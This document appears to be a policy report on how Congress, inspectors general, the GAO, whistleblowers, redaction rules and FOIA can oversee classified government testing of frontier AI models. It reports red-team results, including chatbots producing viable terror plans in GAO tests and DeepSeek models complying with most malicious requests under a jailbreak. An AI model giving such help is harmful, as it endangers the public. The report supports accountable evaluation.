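The Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Inspectors General in the Federal Government* (2026) counts 70 inspectors general established by law. A review can begin because a statute requires it, Congress or the president requests it, or the inspector general has heard of a possible problem. Investigations look for misconduct by individuals. Audits cover whole programs and need more evidence and documentation than inspections, which usually cover one site or one aspect of a program. A committee with doubts about a single AI test would probably do best to request an inspection first.

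Inspectors general have a right to their own agency's records. The defense department's inspector general can also subpoena witnesses from outside the government, who could include a developer's staff, after giving the Attorney General seven days' notice. Title 5 of the U.S. Code, *Government Organization and Employees*, grants that subpoena power and forbids managers to punish an employee for going to an inspector general in good faith.

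The inspector general's office sends its recommendations to the agency head and the relevant committees, and any member of Congress may ask for a copy. If it finds a particularly serious problem, it tells the agency head, who has seven days to pass the report to Congress. When a report contains secrets, the office can write a full version for cleared readers and a redacted one for the public. For example, a law on contract audits, reproduced by govinfo, requires the inspector general to note each redaction and send the committees an unredacted annex within seven days. But the agency decides what is classified, so an inspector general cannot publish a finding that the agency insists on keeping secret.

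### Who covers which tester

Neither an agency's head nor its second-ranking officer may generally stop an inspector general's audit. FedLexGraph's *Inspectors General* reproduces the provision. Congress has made exceptions for several departments that handle national security secrets, and most of the offices involved in AI testing fall under one of these exceptions.

| Part of the process | Inspector general | Who may intervene on security grounds | What Congress hears |
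|---|---|---|---|
| NSA benchmark | NSA; defense department; intelligence community | Secretary of Defense, over the department's inspector general; Director of National Intelligence, over the intelligence community's | Notice within 30 days from the defense inspector general; within seven from the Director |
| CAISI tests | Commerce | Nobody in the department | Ordinary reports |
| NNSA tests | Energy | Secretary of Energy, who may deny access to certain information | Statement from the inspector general within 30 days of the Secretary's notice |
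| CISA's share of the work | Homeland Security | Secretary of Homeland Security | Copy of the Secretary's notice within 30 days |
| Treasury's share of the work | Treasury | Secretary of the Treasury | Copy of the Secretary's notice within 30 days |
| National Cyber Director and science adviser | None | Not applicable | Nothing by this route |

The defense exception matters most, because the NSA runs the benchmark. The Secretary of Defense has "authority, direction, and control" over any audit that needs access to intelligence matters, and may prohibit the audit if he decides national security requires it. The inspector general must then tell the armed services committees and others, and the Secretary has a further 30 days to give them his reasons. A separate provision on the defense intelligence agencies may also let him stop the NSA's own inspector general.

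The Energy Department provision is narrower. According to PolicyRisk's *Additional Provisions with Respect to the Department of Energy*, the Secretary may deny the inspector general access to Restricted Data, nuclear safeguards information and intelligence, but the section does not mention stopping an audit. An auditor of the NNSA's model tests could lose access to the questions and answers but still count the tests and check their dates and staffing. PolicyRisk's *Government Organization and Employees* shows that the Homeland Security secretary can stop an audit but must give the inspector general written reasons within seven days. The U.S. Code gives the Treasury secretary a similar power.

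These notices are useful in themselves. If a committee learns that the Secretary of Defense has halted an audit of the AI benchmark, it knows that someone thought the audit worth starting, and it can demand an explanation in closed session. But an inspector general who expects the Secretary to intervene may never open the audit, and Congress would then receive no notice.

The Secretary of Commerce has no such power to block an inspector general. The department's Office of Inspector General describes its authority as covering all the department's programs and operations (Commerce Department OIG, 2026). That would include CAISI's testing agreements, even those that involve no payment. CAISI is therefore the easiest of the testers to audit. If its work moves to the NSA, it will fall under an inspector general whom the Secretary of Defense can block.

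The largest gap is at the White House, where none of the 70 inspectors general covers the National Cyber Director or the science adviser. An auditor at the NSA could read the agency's copies of letters to the White House but could not ask for records of the discussion there. If officials settled a disagreement about a model in a White House meeting, their reasons might be recorded only in files that no inspector general can open.

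No single inspector general covers the whole framework. Several could run a joint review, and a council of inspectors general settles disputes over jurisdiction. But someone would have to organize the review, and each department head could still withhold that department's part.

### The dismissals of 2025

A president can also dismiss an inspector general over an audit he or she dislikes. The law requires the president to give Congress written reasons 30 days before the removal, and a 2022 amendment increased the detail required. On 24 January 2025, four days into his second term, President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, including the defense department's, without giving the 30 days' notice.

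Eight of the dismissed inspectors general sued. The government argued that the notice requirement could not limit the president's constitutional power to remove executive officers. In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes ruled that the dismissals had broken the law, but she declined to reinstate the plaintiffs because the president could give notice and dismiss them again a month later. On that reasoning, the notice rule delays a dismissal by 30 days and gives Congress time to object, but does not prevent the president from removing an inspector general.

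The Congressional Research Service notes in *An Introduction to Oversight of Offices of Inspector General* that presidents who seemed to disregard the independence of inspectors general have typically drawn criticism from both parties. That criticism did not prevent the 2025 dismissals. An acting inspector general signed the Commerce office's annual list of the department's main problems, published in December 2025. Acting officials can do good work, but they have less standing in a dispute with a cabinet secretary.

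Still, in 2026 the inspectors general for agriculture and for tax administration both criticized how their agencies manage AI. These audits mostly checked whether agencies had followed the administration's own rules, so they are only modest evidence of independence. Concluding that the NSA had wrongly cleared a model would test an inspector general's independence much more.

### What auditors have examined so far

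No finished or announced audit of CAISI or its predecessor, the AI Safety Institute, is publicly known. The Commerce Department OIG's *FY 2026 Work Plan* (2026), published in March, includes two projects specific to NIST, one on manufacturing awards and the other on semiconductor subsidies. The latest reports and announcements that the office listed in early November don't include one on CAISI either. Press and congressional accounts of model testing at the NSA and NNSA mention no audit, but this is weaker evidence because an intelligence agency's inspector general may keep even a report's title secret.

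The absence is not very surprising. The Commerce office has issued an average of 29 audit reports a year since 2023, for a department that spends around $11 billion annually. CAISI's $10 million is less than a thousandth of that. The office ranks projects by risk, but it must also do many audits that Congress requires, particularly of broadband grants. It considers requests from Congress and tips from its hotline, and adds projects during the year. A committee letter requesting an audit of CAISI might accomplish more than another letter asking the White House for the results.

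The Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General (OIG) has audited technical work at NIST before. CyberScoop's *Federal audit reveals NIST's NVD is plagued by poor planning and duplication* describes its report on the National Vulnerability Database, a public catalog of known software flaws. The auditors found 27,000 unprocessed flaws and work that duplicated a similar program at CISA. They could also examine whether CAISI and the NSA are duplicating work, since both may be testing the same models for the same abilities. However, the OIG's *Top Management and Performance Challenges Facing the Department of Commerce* (2025) covers AI mainly as a tool for the department's own staff. According to MeriTalk, the energy department's inspector general has warned that the department has no department-wide framework for governing AI, but this is also a separate issue from testing a model's knowledge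 of weapons.

### The Government Accountability Office

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit office, can freely examine Commerce and most other departments, and the president cannot dismiss its head. It has also reviewed the National Cyber Director's work on cybersecurity strategy, so it can partly fill the oversight gap at the White House. However, the president or the budget director can prevent it from suing for some records of internal deliberation.

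The Government Accountability Office (GAO) has much less access to intelligence agencies than to other agencies. It can normally sue an agency that refuses to provide records, but not when the records concern activities that the president has designated as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence. Intelligence Community Directive 114, issued by the Director of National Intelligence in 2011, instructs agencies to cooperate with the GAO and not to withhold a record merely because it is classified. But the directive generally excludes audits of core intelligence work, such as collection and analysis, and leaves that oversight to the congressional intelligence committees.

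The NSA would want to call the AI benchmark an intelligence activity to keep the GAO out, but it would want to deny that to avoid a duty to brief the intelligence committees. It could not comfortably do both, so either the GAO or the committees should be able to gain access.

The GAO's recent work gives some idea of what it might find. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes an October 2026 GAO report on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Four of the 10 project officials said their requirements were not aligned with the department's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. The office that teaches those principles had filled three of its 10 posts. Auditors can make findings like these from a questionnaire and a staff list, without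 expertise in machine learning.

The GAO's covert tests of four chatbots departed from its usual reviews of government programs. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reports that the developers did not know about the tests, and that the GAO showed the models' output to outside experts, who confirmed that the suggested explosives would detonate. An audit office can therefore rely on outside experts for technical judgment it lacks.

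### A hypothetical audit

Suppose the NSA tests an unreleased model in the spring of 2027 and finds it below the threshold. The developer releases it, and two months later criminals use it to break into a hospital chain's computer systems. A committee asks an inspector general whether the test was sound. The inspector general's auditors have clearances and know how to examine a program, but none of them has worked in AI.

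Auditors would start with a list of the models the NSA had received. Agencies often keep such lists badly. MeriTalk's *USDA AI Systems Lack Key Cybersecurity Controls, OIG Finds* reports that the agriculture department listed 82 uses of AI by asking its own offices to report them, so its inspector general could not verify that the list was complete. At the NSA, auditors could compare the agency's log with CAISI's records and the developers' letters. They could also check whether the NSA tested the version that the developer released. If the developer trained the model further after the test, the result might be a poor guide to the released product.

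Auditors could next check the dates of access and the hours worked. The order allows up to 30 days of access, but the NSA might have had the model for 30 days and worked on it for four. Timesheets and computing bills would show this. Staffing is a reasonable concern because the order provided no new money and, as the Congressional Research Service observed in July, left the resources for the benchmark unclear.

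The auditors would then read the drafts and emails for disagreements, such as a tester's objection that the model had needed more time. They would not need to know who was right to see that a manager had deleted an objection from the final report. They would also check whether CISA, which the NSA director must consult, received the result before or after the decision.

Auditors could also trace what happened to warnings about software flaws. The order directs the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse with the NSA, CISA and industry to find such flaws and distribute fixes, according to the Federal Register text. If the model had found a flaw in hospital software during the test, the auditors could establish when the testers told the clearinghouse and whether a patch followed. This might matter more to the hospitals than whether the model was above the threshold.

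Auditors are most likely to find that some of the records don't exist. ExecutiveGov's *TIGTA Recommends IRS Improve AI Risk Documentation* (2026) reports that the tax service's inspector general examined five high-impact uses of AI and found that two had no documented impact assessment and four had no documentation of data-quality testing. Staff said they had done the checks, and they may well have, but nobody can review or repeat the checks without a record of them.

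None of this would show the committee whether the test could have detected the ability the criminals used. To find out, the inspector general would need people who understand both hacking and AI models. They might run the same test on a model already known to have the ability and see whether it scored above the threshold. They would also have to judge whether the testers gave the new model suitable tools and enough attempts, since a capable model can fail a test if it lacks either.

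The GAO's own tests show how much such judgments depend on test design. The GAO agreed with Anthropic that the tests included too few trials for statistical significance, MeriTalk reported. It also left open whether the chatbots would help an attacker more than an ordinary internet search, according to International Business Times UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026). The GAO had good reason to call the plans dangerous, but its method could not show how much the chatbots had contributed to the danger.

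Suitable experts would be scarce, because they would need clearances and should not work for the developer or the NSA's testing team. Some could come from the federally funded laboratories that the Federation of American Scientists has proposed as second assessors.

Even without experts, the auditors could ask whether the NSA had ever tried its test on a model known to be dangerous, whether anyone outside the testing team had reviewed the method, and whether the agency had written down the threshold before it saw the result. If all three answers were no, the auditors would have good reason to distrust the NSA's conclusion that the model was not dangerous, though they would not have proof that it was. The Commerce inspector general found a weakness like the last of these at the patent office, which was using AI tools without measurable objectives for judging whether they worked.

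### Reporting an "urgent concern"

A tester may notice something during an evaluation that an auditor misses a year later. Under the U.S. Code, an employee of the NSA or one of its contractors who wants to tell Congress about an "urgent concern" may report it in writing to the Defense Department's inspector general. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether the complaint appears credible and send it to the head of the department, who then has seven days to forward it to the intelligence committees. If the inspector general does not find it credible, the employee may contact the committees directly after giving notice and getting instructions on how to protect the secrets involved.

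An urgent concern is, roughly, a serious or flagrant problem in an intelligence activity, or a false statement to Congress about such an activity. Differences of opinion on public policy don't count. A tester who knew that the NSA had reported a test as complete after running only half of it would have a strong case, but one who only thought the threshold was too high might not.

In 2019 the intelligence community's inspector general judged a complaint about President Trump's phone call with the president of Ukraine to be credible and urgent. The acting Director of National Intelligence withheld it on the Justice Department's advice that the call was not an intelligence activity, and released it only after a public dispute. Trump dismissed the inspector general the following year. Congress has since given inspectors general the authority to decide what counts as an urgent concern, so a department's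 lawyers should find it harder to block a complaint about the AI benchmark by arguing that it does not involve an intelligence activity.

CAISI's staff cannot use this route because Commerce is not an intelligence agency. They can go to the Commerce inspector general, with the usual protection against reprisal, but that office has no special channel to the intelligence committees.

It is less clear whether the urgent-concern law covers employees of AI companies. It does if their employer is an NSA contractor. A developer that only lends the NSA a model under the voluntary framework is probably not one, though it could have an NSA contract for something unrelated. An engineer who noticed that the company had sent the NSA a weakened version of its model would need a lawyer to find out whether the law applied.

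The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 with bipartisan support, would fill part of this gap. It would forbid companies to punish workers who tell federal officials, Congress or their own managers about AI security vulnerabilities or dangers to public safety or national security. Workers could complain to the Labor Department and later sue, and employment contracts could not waive these rights. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, already protects some employees of frontier developers who report catastrophic risks, but a federal law would apply more broadly. Like the other pending bills, Grassley's will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it. Even if it becomes law, it probably won't entitle engineers to pass on classified test results, which would still have to go through an inspector general or a cleared committee.

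## Unclassified summaries and redacted reports

After a classified AI test, most legislators, and everyone without a clearance, will have to rely on whatever version of the report the agency releases. Order 14409 doesn't require a public version, but agencies write them for many other secret reports, and a committee or an inspector general could press for one.

### From secret report to public version

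Officials can redact a classified report by blacking out the secret passages and releasing the rest, or they can write a new summary that omits the secrets. Readers of a redacted report can usually see where passages are missing and roughly how long they are, while a summary can omit material without leaving a visible gap.

The work begins with markings in the secret report itself. Executive Order 13526 requires agencies to show which portions of a classified document are classified, and at what level. In practice writers put letters before each paragraph, such as (S) for Secret or (U) for unclassified. Officials preparing a public version then typically do the following:

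1. They collect the unclassified paragraphs, most of which they can release as they stand.
2. They go through the classified paragraphs and decide what to omit and what to reword in more general terms.
3. They check whether harmless facts reveal something when put together, since the order lets an agency classify a combination of unclassified facts.
4. They send the draft to every agency whose secrets the report draws on, because normally only that agency can declassify them.

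The last step could be slow for the AI benchmark, because an NSA report might mention a software flaw that an allied intelligence service had found, and the developer would want to check the draft for trade secrets. Reports on nuclear evaluations are also hard to review because documents containing Restricted Data generally don't need paragraph markings, so a reviewer may have to start from the whole text. The Department of Energy publishes a guide to the subjects that may involve Restricted Data, such as improvised nuclear devices and the locations of nuclear weapons, but a trained reviewer still has to judge each sentence.

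Readers often lose little when a public version rewords classified details. The CIA's public paper *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* (2002) referred to "a few tens of thousands" of centrifuges, where a secret estimate had given about 25,000. It also said that Iraq's illicit oil earnings had more than quadrupled, but left out the dollar figures.

Other changes mislead readers. Writers may drop the classified version's caveats about how sure the analysts were. They may select the findings that suit the agency, which for a safety test will often be the reassuring ones. They may also use wording too vague to be disproved, such as that a model "showed some ability to assist with cyber operations", which would be true of nearly every frontier model.

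### The Iraq white paper

The CIA released its white paper on Iraq a week before Congress was due to vote on going to war. The paper was the public version of a classified National Intelligence Estimate (NIE), a joint judgment that the US intelligence agencies had just finished. The White House released parts of the NIE in July 2003, and the Australian Parliament's *Appendix F* reprints them, so anyone can compare them with the white paper. The Senate Intelligence Committee compared the two documents in its 2004 report on prewar intelligence. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Key Revisions Were Made to CIA Document*, the committee concluded that removing the NIE's caveats from the white paper had misrepresented the agencies' judgments to the public.

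| Subject | Secret estimate | Key judgments of the white paper |
|---|---|---|
| How much the agencies knew | "We lack specific information on many key aspects of Iraq's WMD programs" | Sentence missing |
| Chemical stockpile | "Little specific information", but probably 100 and possibly 500 metric tons | Probably "a few hundred metric tons", with no caveat |
| Aluminum tubes | Energy Department: probably not for the nuclear program. State Department's intelligence bureau: most likely for artillery rockets | "Some believe" the tubes are for conventional weapons; no agency named |
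| Drones | Air Force intelligence director disagrees that their main purpose is to deliver chemical or biological weapons | "Most analysts believe" one drone is probably for biological weapons |
| Biological weapons | Iraq could deliver them by bombs, missiles, sprayers and agents | Same list, plus "potentially against the US Homeland" |
| Confidence | Selected judgments rated high, moderate or low | No ratings |

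Some of the material omitted from the white paper's key judgments appears in its body, where a legislator who read only the key judgments would have missed it. The body gives the range of 100 to 500 tons but omits the accompanying admission that the agencies had little specific information. It also includes the concession that much about the programs was "yet to be uncovered", which the CIA attributed to Iraqi concealment.

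The most common change, and the smallest, was deleting "we judge" or "we assess". The Carnegie Endowment's *A Tale of Two Intelligence Estimates* (2004) counts five key findings that lost these words. Officials told Senate staff that they made the change "purely for stylistic reasons", since the paper would represent the whole government and "we" no longer fitted. That may be true, but they could have written "intelligence agencies judge" and kept the warning that the finding was an inference. Style also doesn't explain why they cut the caveat about the chemical stockpile.

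The treatment of dissent probably did more harm. Readers learned that "some" specialists doubted the tubes were for centrifuges, but "some" could equally have meant a few junior analysts. They didn't learn that the doubters included the Energy Department's technical experts, or that the Air Force, which had the main responsibility for analyzing drone technology, disagreed about the drones.

Most of the important changes in the public version made Iraq look more dangerous or the agencies more certain. Senator Jay Rockefeller, the committee's vice chairman, said the changes "broke all in one direction", toward greater danger, but there were exceptions. The Carnegie Endowment lists several omissions that made the public version less alarming, including a judgment that Iraq had probably developed genetically engineered biological agents. The CIA also hedged in one place, writing that renewed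 chemical production was "probably" of mustard and nerve agents, which the NIE had stated without qualification.

Tenet declassified one reassuring judgment from the NIE only because a senator who had read the classified version asked for it. The judgment was that Iraq appeared, for the time being, to be stopping short of terrorist attacks on the United States. *Letter to Senator Graham from CIA Director George J. Tenet* explains that the CIA had left its judgments on Saddam Hussein's decision-making out of the white paper partly to avoid showing him how it expected him to act. That is a respectable reason for secrecy, but Tenet declassified the sentence in the same letter, days after the white paper appeared. Members of the public could not have requested the sentence because they did not know it existed.

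Officials produced the white paper by merging an earlier draft with declassified parts of the NIE. The intelligence agencies had begun drafting it in May 2002 at the request of the National Security Council, the president's national security staff. The National Security Archive points to a July draft, written before Congress had asked for the NIE. After a year of investigation, Senate staff could not establish what caused the main differences between the white paper and the NIE. Neither Tenet nor the official who oversaw the NIE could tell them who had added the words about the US homeland.

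Anyone overseeing a summary of an AI test could guard against this fairly easily by asking the agency to keep every draft, with the name of whoever changed it, and having a cleared person from outside the testing team compare the two versions. The comparison would not need technical expertise, but it would not catch errors in the secret report itself. A faithful summary of the NIE would still have been wrong about the chemical stockpile, which inspectors never found after the invasion, though its readers would have known how thin the evidence was.

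The same kind of edits that made Iraq seem more threatening could make an AI model seem safer. If testers wrote "we assess with low confidence that the model is below the threshold", deleting the first six words would present a low-confidence judgment as fact.

### The NNSA's tests of Claude

A government can also publish something useful from a secret test without summarizing the results. The NNSA began testing Anthropic's Claude models in April 2024. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*, NNSA experts tried to get Claude 3 Sonnet, and later Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to give information that could help someone develop nuclear weapons. The tests took place in a top secret environment, which Anthropic believed was a first for a frontier model. Anthropic did not disclose the findings, citing the sensitivity of the work.

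After a year of tests, the National Nuclear Security Administration gave Anthropic a list of "nuclear risk indicators", signs that a conversation may be about building a weapon rather than about energy, medicine or policy. The list was controlled (the agency limited who could have it) but not classified, so Anthropic's staff could use it to build a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into harmful and harmless. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that in preliminary tests the classifier was right 96.2% of the time, caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and raised no false alarms.

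Anthropic generated synthetic test prompts from examples supplied by the NNSA, partly to avoid showing the agency its users' conversations. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that there were more than 300 prompts. The NNSA confirmed that the classifier's scores matched the correct labels.

From these figures a reader can estimate what share of the prompts were harmful, which Anthropic did not state. If the classifier made no mistakes on harmless prompts, all its errors came from the 5.2% of harmful prompts that it missed. An overall error rate of 3.8% then means that about 73% of the prompts were harmful (3.8 divided by 5.2). With 300 prompts, that would be roughly 220 harmful ones, of which the classifier missed about 11, and 80 harmless ones.

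The 96% therefore depends on the mix of harmful and harmless prompts. With equal numbers of each, the same classifier would have scored about 97.4%. 80 harmless prompts are also too few to show that false alarms are very rare, since a classifier that wrongly flagged 3% of harmless conversations would still have a fair chance of flagging none of the 80. Almost all real conversations about nuclear topics are harmless, so even a low rate of false alarms matters. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 is harmful and the classifier wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Out of 100,000 conversations, it would catch about 95 harmful ones and wrongly flag about 1,000 harmless ones.

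Anthropic saw false alarms once it began using the classifier on real traffic. During a period of news about the Middle East, the classifier flagged conversations that were only about current events. A further step that reviews several flagged conversations together identified them as harmless. Anthropic also reported that the classifier caught the company's own testers, who did not know it was running. This is encouraging, but Anthropic did not say how many false alarms there were or how many testers were caught.

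Readers can't learn what the NNSA found from any of these numbers. The 96% figure measures how well a filter recognizes a kind of conversation, whereas the secret tests examined what Claude could tell a person who wanted a weapon. A filter could score 96% whether the model could provide no dangerous information or a great deal of it. The NNSA's decision to write the list is weak evidence that it took the risk seriously, but it might have done so as a precaution against later models.

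Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, has called the company's promise security theater. She argues that a model is only as good as its training data, so the classifier is moot if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets. A possible reply is that a capable model might work out sensitive details from published physics, or save a weapons program time by organizing public information. The secret findings would do much to settle this disagreement. If true, an unclassified sentence such as "Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave no answer that our experts considered useful to a weapons program" would have been more informative to the public than the classifier's accuracy.

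The list of indicators is still a good model for handling secrets. The NNSA turned classified knowledge into something people without clearances could use, and Anthropic planned to offer the approach to other developers. But the approach does more to protect secrets than to provide accountability, because outsiders learned nothing about whether the agency had tested well.

### Scores that governments have published

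UK AISI publishes much more about cyber tests. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the model solved 73% of expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model had solved before April 2025. It was also the first model to complete "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company network that UK AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. It completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

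UK AISI and CAISI later used the same simulation for their joint assessment of Kimi K3, and NIST published considerably more than the average scores. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in 1 of 10 attempts, while the strongest publicly released closed models had done so in 6 and 7 of 10. On a public test of 41 flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never ran its own code on the target, while the best models did so for an average of 20 flaws.

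Counts like these let a reader judge how reliable a comparison is. With only ten attempts, a model that succeeds 3 times might have a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, so the gap between Mythos Preview's 3 successes and Kimi K3's 1 could easily be luck. The gap between 1 and 7 is much harder to explain by luck. A summary that called one model "significantly" better without giving the counts would not have let readers tell these cases apart.

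NIST also published the test's limits alongside the results. The simulated network had no active defenders, the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, and the designers had deliberately left a path through the network. The agencies had also switched off the American models' safeguards, which stay on in the versions customers use. The CIA's editors removed caveats like these from the key judgments on Iraq.

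Even so, the joint assessment shows how easily a summary can be selective. Its opening bullet points give Kimi K3's average of 17 steps but omit its one complete takeover of the network, which most people would find more alarming. The takeover appears only near the end of the page. Anyone could find it because the agencies published the whole page, but nobody outside would have known about it if they had released only the opening points.

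CAISI's earlier reports on Chinese models covered more subjects. In September 2025 it published an evaluation of several DeepSeek models. The most secure of them complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American models. The report also measured how often the models repeated Chinese government narratives. In November 2025 CAISI evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking and found it the most capable Chinese model at its release, but behind the leading American ones. Omissions are easier to notice when an agency uses the same headings every time. Because these reports had set an expectation, Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP could complain when the results on propaganda reportedly disappeared.

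Announcing a test beforehand also helps. When UK AISI published results for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, it said it intended to test Kimi K3 in the same way once the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) were public. If no result had followed, readers would have known to ask for it.

### What harm the figures could do

There is no public evidence that any of these scores has helped an attacker. If any has, it is probably one from the Kimi K3 assessment, which reported that the model could attack a weakly defended network and that its safeguards did not prevent this. NIST released the assessment on 23 July, four days before the developer, Moonshot AI, was due to release the weights. A criminal might have chosen Kimi K3 because of it. But the browser test was already public, and the assessment gave defenders a few days' warning that they would not otherwise have had.

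The risk is greater for an unreleased model, because foreign intelligence services can learn from a very high score which company's weights are most worth stealing. Anthropic had already announced Mythos Preview and its abilities, so UK AISI's figures probably added little to this risk. An agency that published a score for a model that had not been announced might do real damage.

Scores may also expose the tester's weaknesses. If an agency published its results for ten kinds of attack and never mentioned an eleventh, an adversary might guess that the agency could not test for it. Tenet worried similarly about giving Iraq a "blueprint" of what American intelligence could and could not do. The argument has some force, but it would justify withholding almost anything, including evidence that an agency tests badly.

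Nuclear results are the hardest case because a grade can reveal a secret. If the NNSA announced that a public model had correctly answered a particular question about weapon design, anyone could ask the model that question and know that the answer was right. A total of 12 correct answers out of 50 would reveal much less, since nobody could tell which 12 were correct, but from a total of 49, a weapons program would learn that it could trust nearly everything the model wrote. The NNSA could reasonably publish the number of questions, the dates of the test, and only a broad range for the score. Cyber scores carry less of this risk because an attacker can test an exploit by running it.

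### State rules on redaction

Two states have rules for how developers redact the safety documents they publish. *California SB 53* (2025) requires a large developer releasing a new frontier model to publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The developer may redact what is necessary to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with the law. The published version must describe the "character and justification" of each redaction, as far as the reason for the redaction allows, and the developer must keep the unredacted text for five years.

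A developer can satisfy the rule with a sentence such as "we removed a description of two software flaws that the vendor has not yet fixed". A reader would then know what was missing and could ask in three months whether the vendor had fixed the flaws. The exception is wide, though, because a company could claim that even describing a cut would endanger national security, particularly if the cut concerned a classified test.

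The rule gives no one an explicit right to read the full text. California's attorney general, who enforces the law, could presumably demand it in an investigation. An earlier bill, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, would have given the attorney general outright access to the developer's unredacted safety protocol, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Without a right of access, the duty to keep the full text is useful mainly after something has gone wrong.

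New York's rule, in the New York Legislature's *Transparency requirements* (2026), is almost word for word the same as California's and takes effect on 1 January 2027. It is part of the RAISE Act, the state's law on frontier AI. According to the law firm Davis Polk (2026), New York is also creating an office in its Department of Financial Services that will review developers' risk assessments and can write further regulations. That office might eventually set a standard for describing redactions, which California's law leaves to developers. New York's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

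Some developers redacted their reports before either law required an explanation. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) opens with a notice that the internal version has more detail on proprietary matters, information that could help attackers, and preliminary analyses. The notice is better than silence, but it describes the cuts only by category. The California law also may not permit cutting preliminary analyses, since being unfinished does not make an analysis a trade secret or a danger to the public.

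Even a full and honest document may be impossible to check. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, found that outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results in Anthropic's report on those models, because the results depended on the company's own testing methods. Companies and agencies are answerable for the numbers they publish, and both state laws forbid materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but no one can confirm a number until someone else is able to run the test.

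The state rules apply to developers, not federal agencies, but the NSA could voluntarily adopt the same practice and list in each public summary what it cut and why. Such a list would have exposed the worst omissions from the Iraq white paper, because the CIA would have had to write that it had removed the names of dissenting agencies and find a security reason for doing so.

### A model summary

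The following paragraph is a public summary of an invented test of an invented model. Its sentences are numbered for reference in the table below.

> (1) From 3 to 24 March 2027, six of our staff tested version 2.1 of Model X, which the developer gave us with its safeguards switched off. (2) The model completed a simulated attack on a company network in 4 of 20 attempts. (3) On the same network, the strongest model already on sale succeeded in 9 of 20 attempts, and an older model we knew to be weak succeeded in none. (4) The network had no human defenders, so these figures probably overstate what the models could do against a well-run company. (5) We planned 20 attempts at a second exercise but finished only 5 before our access ended. (6) We judge with moderate confidence that Model X is below the threshold; one of our three reviewers disagreed because of the unfinished exercise. (7) We removed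 the threshold and a description of two unpatched software flaws, and the intelligence committees and our inspector general have the full report.

| Sentence | What a reader can check |
|---|---|
| 1 | Whether the agency tested the version that the developer released, and whether the time and staff were adequate |
| 2 | How uncertain the result is, since 4 in 20 fits a true success rate of roughly 6% to 44% |
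| 3 | Whether the test can tell strong models from weak ones, and whether Model X adds much to the existing danger |
| 4 | Whether the conditions resemble a real attack |
| 5 | Whether the agency finished what it planned |
| 6 | How sure the testers were, and whether the dissenter had a good reason |
| 7 | Whether the cuts seem justified, and whom to ask about them |

A careful reader of this summary could object that twenty attempts are too few to be sure that Model X is weaker than the model on sale, and that the unfinished exercise might have been the more important one. An agency may not want to invite such objections. Reviewers may also be less willing to dissent if they know the public will hear of it, although the summary need not name them.

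The paragraph would be little help to an attacker because it doesn't describe the flaws, the layout of the network or the model's methods. An agency worried about theft could delay publishing it until the developer announced the model. Readers still have to trust that the agency reported its numbers honestly, since confirming that the model succeeded only 4 times would require access to the full report and the test logs.

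## Information requests and the courts

Committees and inspectors general choose whether to investigate a classified evaluation. The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone request records from a federal agency without giving a reason, and sue if the agency refuses. In 2026 a nonprofit filed a FOIA request for the rules of the AI testing framework. The government withheld every page it found, but its list of those pages is one of the few official descriptions of the framework.

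### From request to lawsuit

A requester has to describe the records well enough for staff to find them. The agency then has 20 working days to decide whether to release them, and can take 10 more in unusual circumstances. A requester who shows a "compelling need" can ask the agency to expedite the request, and the agency must decide whether to do so within 10 calendar days. A requester who is refused normally has to appeal within the agency before suing, but can go straight to court if the agency misses its deadline.

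In principle, the law favors the requester. In a case over Justice Department records, the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado summarized the usual rules: the judge considers the refusal afresh, reads the exemptions narrowly, and expects the agency to justify what it withholds. The judge can order the agency to produce any record it has improperly withheld.

Plaintiffs still have to argue about documents they have never seen. To make this fairer, a federal appeals court ruled in *Vaughn v. Rosen* (1973) that an agency must describe what it is withholding and explain why, in a list now called a Vaughn index. The agency must also release any part of a record that it can reasonably separate from the exempt parts, so one secret paragraph does not usually justify withholding a whole document.

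This process can take years, while the NSA's review of a model lasts at most 30 days. The New Civil Liberties Alliance asked the FBI about payments to social media companies in January 2023 and was still asking a judge to compel an answer in June 2026, according to its *NCLA Urges D.C. Court to End FBI's Stonewalling over Payments* (2026). In another suit against the FBI, begun in 2023, the plaintiffs complained in February 2026 that the index lacked the required justifications, according to a court filing posted by Judicial Watch (2026).

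### The exemptions that matter for AI testing

FOIA has nine exemptions, and four of them are likely to come up in a dispute over AI testing.

| Exemption | What it protects | Likely examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Information properly classified under an executive order | The NSA's benchmark and threshold |
| 3 | Information that another statute specifically protects | Restricted Data; NSA activities |
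| 4 | Trade secrets and confidential commercial information from outside the government | Details of an unreleased model; a developer's customer list |
| 5 | Internal documents that an opponent in a lawsuit could not normally obtain | Drafts; legal advice; advice to the president |

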